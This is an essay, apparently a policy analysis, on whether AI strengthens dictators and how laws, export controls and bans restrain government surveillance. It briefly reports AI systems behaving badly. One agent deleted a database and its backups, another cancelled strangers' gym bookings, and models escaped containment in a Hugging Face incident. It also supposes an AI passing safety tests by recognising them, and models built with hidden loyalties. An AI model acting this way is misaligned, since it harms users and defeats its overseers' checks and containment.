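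This argument shows that a ruler will depend less on people, but it gives weaker support for the claim that he will be no safer. A dictator can watch and reward 500 engineers much more easily than the Stasi's 91,000 employees, and he can set one team to check another's work. But each engineer has more power than a Stasi officer had. The argument also holds only while these systems need engineers. Gunitsky acknowledges this limit, reporting that an AI researcher told him the systems would soon run themselves. Davidson and colleagues likewise imagine developers replacing their own employees with AI.

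Most authoritarian governments cannot build the most advanced systems and will have to rent them. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' plans. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched them off for all its customers until the end of the month. A ruler whose police depended on either model would have lost access for more than two weeks. He would also have to worry about the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe, since a foreign supplier could build them into a model he cannot inspect.

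Rulers have hired foreign guards before, sometimes because foreigners had no ties to local rivals. The Byzantine emperors had their Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by the American Erik Prince half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion that could put down revolts.

AI can also fail a ruler without anyone betraying him. Schneier's collected *Essays* (2026) describes an AI agent that had trouble with a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Reports in August described another agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. A soldier who receives a badly worded order may ask what it means or quietly ignore it. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines removes the risk of mutiny but also loses that protection.

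### What today's AI can and cannot do

The steps in this argument need very different technology.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Compare officials' records to find corruption or disloyalty | Tools that China had by 2019 |
| Replace newsreaders, some censors and clerks | Today's generative AI, with human supervision |
| Disrupt opponents' computer networks with a small team | Today's best models |
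| Replace senior officials, intelligence analysts and AI engineers | AGI |
| Fire on a crowd without soldiers' consent | Autonomous weapons that work without a human crew |
| Arrest, guard and interrogate people without police | AGI and capable robots |
| Defeat rival armies and governments with almost no helpers | AI well beyond the best human experts |

The entry on computer networks reflects recent progress in AI hacking. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos is so good at hacking that a group would need fewer people for a targeted attack. Such an attack could help a coup by disabling a television station or a ministry's email for a day, but people would still have to occupy the buildings.

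Shooting people is easier to automate than governing them. Armed drones already let a small crew kill from a distance without having to look at the victims' faces, although people still launch, rearm and repair the drones. The Iranian government survived the protests of January 2026 because enough men were willing to fire into crowds. With autonomous weapons, it could have avoided depending on their willingness. But those weapons could not have carried out the arrests afterwards or kept the oil fields working, so a government that had them but no robots would still need many people to cooperate day to day.

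### A state that no longer needs its people

If robots and AGI did most of a country's work, its rulers would have less reason to treat their people well. Governments have a selfish interest in healthy, educated citizens who pay taxes and do not rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that automation could remove this incentive, because the owners of AI would provide most of the government's revenue. Oil states are a partial precedent, since a government funded by oil needs much less tax from its citizens.

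Bullock and colleagues fit this into a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. A state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights is an "absent Leviathan" (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state), and one strong enough to crush society is a "despotic Leviathan". Bullock and colleagues describe how AGI could push a free country towards despotism. It would make society far more legible, meaning easier for officials to measure and so to regulate. It could also take over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, such as whether to overlook a minor offence.

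Technology has shifted the balance of power between governments and citizens before. Bullock and colleagues cite Van Noort's argument that factory work helped bring about democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. A government that owned automated factories would not face strikes there.

AGI could also weaken a dictator's control if citizens, companies and criminals had it too. Bengio's comparison between one person and a majority assumes that the one person has much better AI. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that social media had helped both organisers and repressive governments, depending on who used it better, and that she expected the same of AI. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) write that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but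 also helps activists organise and expose corruption. AI helps activists most when governments and citizens have similar tools, but a government that controls the country's data centres and licenses its chatbots can keep the better ones for itself.

### Would a dictator handle powerful AI worse?

Separately, Bengio claimed in 2023 that authoritarian governments would make less safe decisions about powerful AI than democracies would. One of his reasons is that dictators trust their own beliefs too much. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which uses only the explanation that best fits the data, and democratic decision-making to Bayesian averaging, which weights every plausible explanation by its probability.

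Suppose a government must decide whether to release a new AI that has passed a safety test. A safe system would pass with probability 0.9. A dangerous one would pass with probability 0.6, because it can sometimes recognise a test and behave well. Releasing a safe system benefits the country by 10 units, and releasing a dangerous one harms it by 100.

A maximum-likelihood decision-maker compares 0.9 with 0.6, concludes that the system is safe, expects to gain 10 units and releases it. A Bayesian who originally thought that safety and danger were equally likely would calculate:

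P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

expected value of release = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34

The Bayesian therefore keeps the system locked up, despite having the same evidence and values. The two methods usually agree when there is enough data, so the difference matters most when evidence is scarce, as it will be for the first systems more capable than their testers.

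Real democracies usually count votes rather than average beliefs in this way. If 60 of 100 legislators think the system is safe and 40 think it is dangerous, a simple majority will release it, just as the maximum-likelihood dictator does. The minority can prevent this only if it has a veto or can convince some of the others that the possible loss is too large. Popular beliefs also gain weight from things like money and media access, rather than from how well they predicted the evidence. A dictator can also consult ten advisers and weigh their views, if they aren't too afraid to give them.

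Averaging does not always lead to caution either. If the Bayesian had started 90 per cent sure that the system was safe, they would have put the chance of danger after the test at about 7 per cent and the expected value of release at about +2.4 units, and so would have released the system. A country whose voters initially trusted AI developers could reach the same decision as the dictator.

Bengio expects authoritarian governments to care more about keeping power than about harm to their people or to humanity. That could make them reckless with other people's lives, but it also gives them a strong motive to be cautious about losing control of AI, since a machine nobody can control would threaten the dictator's own position.

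### What frightened people tell a ruler

The best support for Bengio's claim is that dictators lack information. In 1958, Chinese officials who wanted to please Mao Zedong reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain based on such reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. But an AI model trained on the reports would have repeated the error with false precision.

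Beijing still judges local officials by how well they keep order, so the officials manipulate the measures of their own compliance, as Anastasopoulos and Lian note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Repression also makes ordinary people careful about what they write, so their writing contains less information for an AI to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Using data on censorship in China, Yang found that AI censors became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased. Their accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people showed what they really thought, and more data did not easily fix the problem.

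A ruler can avoid some of this by measuring things directly. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler with the same images could check up on his governors, and AI makes such checks cheaper. He could also use satellite images to check harvests and roads, but not to find out whether a general would obey an order to shoot, which the general himself may not know until he receives it.

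AI could even make a ruler's illusions worse. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline Of Western Civilization, Optimized*, argues that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". An official who prepares a briefing with a government-approved chatbot gets only the answers the government allows. The leadership could give its analysts an uncensored model, but it would have to decide whom to trust with accurate information, and those analysts would still need the courage to pass it on.

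### Democracies race and make mistakes too

Bengio does not think democracies are safe. His 2024 warning about a race to AGI also applied to loss of control, and he pointed out that private companies were doing all the most advanced work under almost no restrictions. In July 2026, the American company OpenAI lost control of its models in the incident at Hugging Face. According to Schneier, OpenAI had turned off the models' safety filters for a hacking test and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them, but they broke out.

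*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also questions the assumption that autocracies gain more from AI because no courts or voters hold them back. Freedom from scrutiny lets a government act quickly, but also lets mistakes go unreported. Bengio made this point more directly in 2024 than in his Bayesian comparison, writing that totalitarian regimes lack good ways of correcting themselves and might let a rogue superintelligence emerge by accident.

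Two disasters in 1986 illustrate the difference. In January the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. An American commission published the engineers' warnings within five months. In April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that lowering the control rods in such reactors could briefly increase their power, but the operators on duty did not know this. In August Soviet officials were still telling foreign experts that the operators were mainly to blame.

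One pair of accidents proves little, and secrecy makes a fair comparison of AI safety records impossible. The public knows about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI disclosed it. Outsiders could not tell whether a Chinese military laboratory had had a similar accident. Public correction also happens after the damage, so it would be a much smaller advantage if the first serious failure were irreversible.

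## Laws that ban particular uses of AI

Some legislators have tried to stop governments from misusing AI by banning the most dangerous uses. Bengio asked for such rules in 2019, and the European Union has since passed the most detailed ones. How much these laws restrain a ruler who wants to watch or manipulate his people depends on how they define the banned uses, whom they exempt, and who enforces them.

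### What Bengio asked for in 2019

The Macau Daily Times reported that Bengio suggested data trusts as well as strict regulation of tracking people by their faces. These trusts would be non-profit bodies or legal arrangements through which people own their data and allow its use only for certain purposes. He thought a trust that held enough data could negotiate better terms with large technology companies. A trust would protect people much less against a government, which can order it to hand over its data.

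He also wanted governments or an international body to set the rules. "Self-regulation is not going to work," he told *Nature*, as Common Dreams reported. He compared it to voluntary taxation and said companies that followed ethical guidelines would be at a disadvantage to those that ignored them.

The letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police appeared on 3 April 2019 with 26 signatures. The signatories included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, and staff of Google, Microsoft and Facebook, according to The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019). VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* quotes their complaint that no laws or required standards ensured that the police would use Rekognition without infringing civil liberties. Metz and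 Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*, emphasised a different complaint, that the software was biased against women and people of colour. Amazon could address that bias by making the software more accurate, but this would also give the police a better tool for tracking everyone.

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped offering Rekognition's face recognition to police for a year, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Because this was self-regulation, Amazon could end the pause at any time, and other companies went on selling face recognition to police.

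Bengio served on the steering committee of the Montreal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten ethical principles published in December 2018. Its privacy principle calls for personal spaces free from surveillance and digital evaluation, and for strict protection of people's thoughts and emotions. Its democratic participation principle requires AI systems to be intelligible and open to public scrutiny, debate and control. Its autonomy principle comes closest to Bengio's warning about governments, since it rejects using AI to impose a way of life through oppressive surveillance or incentives. People and organisations sign the declaration voluntarily, and nobody can enforce it.

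### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans in its Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The bans also apply to public bodies, but each member state decides how far its authorities can be fined, so a government could exempt its own police from fines.

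Article 5 prohibits AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A chatbot that secretly steered its users towards bad financial products, as some advisers did in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, could meet all these conditions.

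This ban would be harder to apply to political propaganda. If a ministry's chatbot covertly argued for a new tax, a regulator would have to identify a decision users had made, such as a vote, and show that it had significantly harmed someone. A change of opinion would probably not be enough. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

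The ban on social scoring applies when an AI system rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, such as refusing someone a council flat because of what they post online. Most of the Chinese schemes that inspired fears of social scoring, such as Rongcheng's points and the courts' blacklist of debtors, would fall outside this ban because they did not need AI. The Act regulates only systems that infer from data how to produce their outputs, so a government can still punish people unfairly with simpler software.

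Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or the person's traits. They may use it to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" makes the ban easy to avoid, since an officer can usually find some other fact to add. The Commission's guidelines also exclude from the ban predictions of where crimes will happen and of administrative offences. A government that makes attending a protest an administrative offence may therefore be free to predict who will attend.

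Article 5 also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The American company Clearview AI built its database this way, and European regulators had already fined it under data protection law, including €20 million each in France, Italy and Greece and €30.5 million in the Netherlands. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that EU data protection law does not apply to it. Governments have less need to collect pictures this way because they already hold passport or identity card photographs of most adults.

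Another clause bans AI that uses people's biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It would prohibit a camera system that labelled passers-by as Uyghurs. But the clause exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and also mentions categorising biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". The Commission reads the exemption as covering only the labelling and filtering of datasets, but a government could argue for a wider reading.

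In July 2026 the EU amended the Act without suspending or delaying any of the existing bans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It also added two bans, on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both are due to come into force on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the spread of "nudification" apps and similar systems as the reason for both, and neither concerns political control.

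### Live face recognition

The Act's most detailed ban concerns real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. "Real time" includes short delays, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes before they run a search. Police may use live identification for three purposes:

- to find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
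- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in a serious crime that is on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, the police may use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. A national law must permit this use. The police must first assess its effects on fundamental rights and register the system, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They may not rely solely on a match from the system to make a decision that has adverse legal effects for a person.

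These conditions would prevent routine scanning of crowds if police followed them. But the Act does not ban police from recording a crowd and identifying the people in it later. It classifies this as a high-risk use, which requires documentation, human oversight and, in most cases, approval from a court or another authority. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them.

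A government that wants to punish protesters often only needs to identify them later. Chinese police traced many of the White Paper protesters after they had gone home. The EU has put its strictest limits on live identification, which matters more when police want to arrest someone on the spot or frighten people away, and which people are therefore most likely to notice.

### Police at a banned march

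The Act's first serious test came in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party had a large majority, passed amendments that let police ban events such as Pride marches on the grounds of protecting children. People who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. The amendments also let police use face recognition to identify anyone suspected of a petty offence, even jaywalking. Previously, police could do so only for petty offences punishable by jail time.

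Under the Hungarian system, police submit a picture, and software searches a government database for matches. Whether this breaks the EU's ban depends largely on how quickly the search happens. Four civil liberties organisations argue in Liberties' *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* that police now have a direct connection to the database and could identify marchers during a march. They conclude that the system operates in "real time", even though it compares still images.

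If they are right, using it at the march would be illegal. Attending a Pride march is not a terrorist threat or a crime punishable by four years in prison, and the police would be identifying everyone present instead of one person they were already looking for. Hungary might reply that a petty offence is not a crime, so identifying marchers is not "law enforcement" as the Act defines it. But the definition also covers protecting the public against threats to its security, which was roughly the government's reason for banning the marches. The ban on real-time identification would not apply if the police photographed the crowd and searched for matches the following week.

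Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. Nearly 50 organisations asked the Commission to act before the Budapest march in June 2025. The city held the march as a municipal event, and it drew a record crowd, estimated at 200,000 to 300,000 people. That October, police banned a smaller march in Pécs, and people marched even after Hungary's highest court upheld the ban. In EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law accused the EU of signalling, by staying silent, that governments could ignore the rules.

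ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers saw vans with face-recognition equipment at both marches, and that the authorities began criminal proceedings against the organisers. The threat of face recognition evidently did not keep people away from the Budapest march. Many may have felt safe in such a large crowd, or trusted the city's claim that its own event was legal. Experts doubted that the government had the technical resources to monitor the march, according to Euronews (2025).

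### The same march watched by a security service

The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses it. If Hungary's government had declared the march a threat to national security and assigned the surveillance to its domestic intelligence service, the service could have scanned the crowd live without asking a judge, registering the system or reporting its use to a regulator.

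Because of the word "exclusively", the Act would apply again if the service gave the names to the police so that they could issue fines, since the system would then also be serving law enforcement. The service could avoid this by keeping the names to itself and using them to deny people government jobs or to choose whose phones to tap.

In 2020, in a case brought by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The court associated national security with preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A peaceful march is unlikely to qualify. But the case concerned orders requiring telephone and internet companies to keep their customers' records. The court left measures that a state carries out itself, without imposing duties on such companies,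 largely to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

That convention does cover security services. The European Court of Human Rights applied it in 2023 when it ruled in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, whom police had found with the help of cameras in the Moscow metro. By then, Russia had left the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the court belongs, and had passed a law to ignore the court's new judgments. Even in a country that still obeys the court, a marcher would need some evidence of having been watched in order to sue, and intelligence services rarely provide any.

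Governments insisted on this exclusion because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Intelligence services have legitimate reasons to use face recognition, for example against foreign spies. But security services have also traditionally monitored political opponents, so the Act offers the least protection against organisations like the Stasi.

### The Council of Europe's convention

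The 46-member Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, and early signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan. The convention does not bind a country until that country ratifies it. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and too few had done so by the end of 2025.

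The convention covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other private companies, each country can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks in some other way. Countries must make sure that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, that people can find out when it has significantly affected their rights, and that they have an effective way to complain. The convention only requires each country to consider whether it needs to ban or temporarily suspend certain uses of AI, and does not ban any itself.

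If the country had ratified the convention, police at the march would have to respect these obligations, but the convention would not specifically forbid them to scan the crowd. The country would not have to apply it to the security service at all. Under the convention, national security activities should still respect human rights law and democratic institutions, which adds little to what ratifying countries had already promised in other treaties. Countries report on their compliance to a conference of the parties, and no court can enforce the convention.

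### Limits in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on how the federal government may use face recognition, though older laws provide some protection. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records. Agencies have got around this by buying similar data from commercial brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

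The Privacy Act of 1974, passed after the Watergate scandal, applies more directly to the example of the march. It forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their rights to free speech and assembly. But it exempts records within the scope of an authorised law enforcement activity, and an agency that has opened an investigation into a protest can claim that exemption.

The executive branch has also set rules for how agencies use AI. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to test AI that could significantly affect people's rights, assess its impact and keep it under human oversight. It excludes national security systems, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. A president can also replace such rules at any time, and this memorandum replaced one from the previous year.

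In February 2026 Anthropic tried to set stricter limits than the law did by refusing to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department had insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The dispute mattered partly because American law allows a good deal of surveillance, including the analysis of data the government has bought.

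States and cities have gone further than Congress. In 2019, San Francisco banned its departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Maine has prohibited most government use since 2021, with exceptions for serious crimes, and Washington State generally requires police to get a warrant before using it for continuous surveillance. Since January 2026, Texas has banned its government bodies from using AI for social scoring, in language similar to the EU's. None of these laws binds federal agencies.

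Virginia and New Orleans relaxed their bans in 2022 amid concern about crime. New Orleans then allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes but still restricted general surveillance. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that police there had nonetheless been receiving live alerts for about two years from a private network of more than 200 face-recognition cameras. The police did not operate the cameras, and many of the resulting arrests never appeared in the reports that the city council required. This happened in a city with an elected council, and it came to light because journalists were free to investigate it.

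### China's rules

China regulates AI heavily, but its rules mainly restrict companies and strengthen the government's control of them. Since March 2022, platforms whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of those systems in a national registry and keep them up to date. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as evidence that the government struggles to decide which errors to tolerate. They add that later rules on AI-generated media and chatbots require identity verification, content controls and human review of politically sensitive functions.

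The 2022 rules also protect consumers by letting users switch off personalised recommendations and barring companies from using what they know about customers to charge some of them more. They require companies to spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and politically acceptable content.

A 2024 technical standard sets numerical targets for political control of chatbots. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and revolutionary heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. Developers therefore have to make a chatbot give politically acceptable answers rather than simply avoid politics.

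China's rules on face recognition, which took effect in June 2025, follow a similar pattern. Companies generally need a person's consent, and they may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would do. Nobody may install it in hotel rooms, public bathrooms or changing rooms. In other public places, cameras and face-recognition equipment are lawful if necessary for public security, and the police largely decide what is necessary. China's 2021 privacy law formally covers state bodies, but they need not tell people about the use of their data if doing so would impede official work.

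A Chinese citizen may now be better protected against an intrusive landlord or a shop that scans customers' faces. But the police could still scan everyone at a march in real time on public security grounds. The marchers could not realistically challenge that decision, because the courts answer to the Communist Party.

### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong means of enforcement. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the signatories.

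The call does not prescribe the limits, but its organisers give examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons that kill people, and AI that copies itself without permission. They also list mass surveillance and social scoring, and point out that governments have already agreed to reject these. In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for either purpose.

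China, Russia and Iran were among those 193 members. The recommendation is not binding, does not define mass surveillance precisely and has no penalties, so they could adopt it without giving up much. The governments that rely most on surveillance would have the strongest reason to refuse a binding treaty with inspections.

### Do these laws bind the wrong governments?

The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries with about 450 million people, between 5 and 6 per cent of the world's population. V-Dem estimates that 74 per cent live in autocracies, nearly all of them outside the EU. The most detailed bans therefore protect people who already have independent courts, a free press and elections, and do not bind the governments of China, Russia and Iran. The bans could also make police in democracies less effective against terrorists and kidnappers without freeing anyone from a dictatorship.

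Defenders of the bans can reply that democracies can become authoritarian, so governments should be restricted before they become dangerous. If a city never installs live face recognition, a later authoritarian government won't inherit it. Rulers also still need officials and technicians to operate their systems, and these people can refuse an order more easily if it is illegal than if it is only distasteful. In addition, one country's ruling party cannot repeal EU law. Hungary's parliament changed its own laws on assembly and face recognition in a single day, but to change the AI Act, Orbán would have needed the support of the European Parliament and most of the other EU governments.

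Hungary offers some evidence for both positions, because the Act bound a government that V-Dem classified as an electoral autocracy. The government passed its law six weeks after the EU's bans took effect, and ECNL says the government's use of face recognition has remained unchallenged. However, the system compared still images instead of continuously scanning live video. The government may have designed it with the EU's ban in mind, or the police may have had no better system.

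Voters removed Orbán in April 2026. That month the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 child protection law, which his government had used to ban Pride marches, broke EU law (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). The ruling came nearly five years after the law passed, too late to restrain him, and was more useful to his opponents once they were in power. In October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions, and the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said this would bring Hungary into line with EU rules (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*). That vote concerned what children may see. Magyar's government also inherited the power to use face recognition, and ECNL, writing after the change of government, was still campaigning to repeal the law that grants it.

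The bans are therefore a weak defence against a leader who already controls parliament and the police, unless someone outside the country enforces them quickly. The Commission could have asked the Court of Justice for an interim order against Hungary's use of face recognition, as ECNL and others urged. The bans are probably more effective in countries where courts still work and officials still expect to be held accountable for breaking the law, including several whose democracies V-Dem now finds in decline.

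Democracies could also make trade and aid conditional on similar bans. This works best with countries that want to join the EU, since they must adopt its laws. Serbia, a candidate that V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy, bought face-recognition cameras for Belgrade from the Chinese company Huawei. Its government withdrew draft laws that would have authorised their use in 2021 and again in 2022, after campaigners at home and abroad objected. The cameras stayed up, and Serbians have had to rely on the government's assurance that the face-recognition software is not in use.

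Economic pressure has had less effect on rulers who think their survival is at stake. In 2020 the EU responded to political repression in Cambodia by withdrawing tariff preferences from about a fifth of the country's exports to the EU, worth about €1 billion a year. Cambodia's rulers accepted the loss and excluded the main opposition party from the next election. A condition about face recognition would probably fail too.

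Article 5 also does not stop EU companies from selling the prohibited systems abroad, because it bans only placing them on the EU market and using them there. It bars a French company from selling a social-scoring system to the city of Lyon, for example, but not to a dictator outside Europe.

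## Controls on exports, chips and services

Other laws limit what companies can sell to authoritarian governments. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it supplies certain goods, software or services abroad. They can affect a government that would never ban surveillance at home, if it needs something it cannot make or buy elsewhere.

### Surveillance equipment and software

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). A company needs a licence to supply a listed organisation with American goods, software or technology, and for most items the bureau applies a presumption of refusal. A committee of officials from several departments decides whom to list. The 28 organisations were 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. The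 companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the listing would keep American technology from being used "to repress defenseless minority populations".

The listing restricted what these companies could buy from the United States, but they could still sell to Chinese police and to most of the world. Hikvision's revenue rose from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, and SenseTime raised about $740 million in its 2021 initial public offering in Hong Kong. Both might have grown faster without the listing. There is no public evidence that the police in Xinjiang had to reduce their surveillance.

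The European Union's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, has included rules on "cyber-surveillance" since September 2021. Even if an item is not on the EU's control list, its exporter needs a licence once the national authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. But the regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems, which fits spyware much better than street cameras. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, face recognition may qualify in some circumstances.

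Past sales prompted these rules. Amnesty International found in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had supplied face-recognition equipment to Shanghai's police in 2015. The present regulation might not have stopped that sale, because the police could have given an ordinary reason for the purchase, such as catching thieves.

The best data on the wider trade come from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They searched company websites and news reports for international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 and found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

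China's deals were split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. This is unusual because weak democracies and autocracies tend to be poorer and buy less of other advanced technology. China's surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to weak democracies and autocracies than its exports of products such as robots. American exports had no such bias. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more from China in years of political unrest, just as *AI-tocracy* found that police inside China bought more after unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and mature democracies did not buy more during unrest. Elections tended to become less fair in the same years, but a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, without either causing the other.

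Beraja and colleagues count announced deals, and they know the value of only about 5 per cent of them. Their figures nevertheless suggest that democracies have more influence over this trade than the attention to China implies. The average weak democracy or autocracy in their sample had made 8.5 deals, including 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States. Nearly two-thirds were with other exporters, and for "smart city" systems the second-largest exporter after China was Germany. Western governments could therefore refuse licences for many of these sales, though some buyers would go to China instead.

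### Advanced chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement also covers nearly all such chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, because their factories use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The main limit is 4,800, although the rules also cover some weaker chips. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

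The stated aim of the controls is mainly military and economic. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI, because such AI could affect the rivalry between the US and China. In 2022 a Commerce Department official mentioned that China used supercomputers to monitor its own citizens, but the announcement of the latest rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites national security and does not mention surveillance.

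American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the government began to consider, case by case, licences to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including that the computing power exported could not exceed half of what American customers received and that the chips could not go to military or weapons users. American regulations count national police as military users, so China's police should not have received any, but exporters cannot easily check who uses a chip once it is in China.

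Chinese companies could also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad. These sales had required a licence since November 2023, but the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left people unsure whether they still did. The bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement remained fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime.

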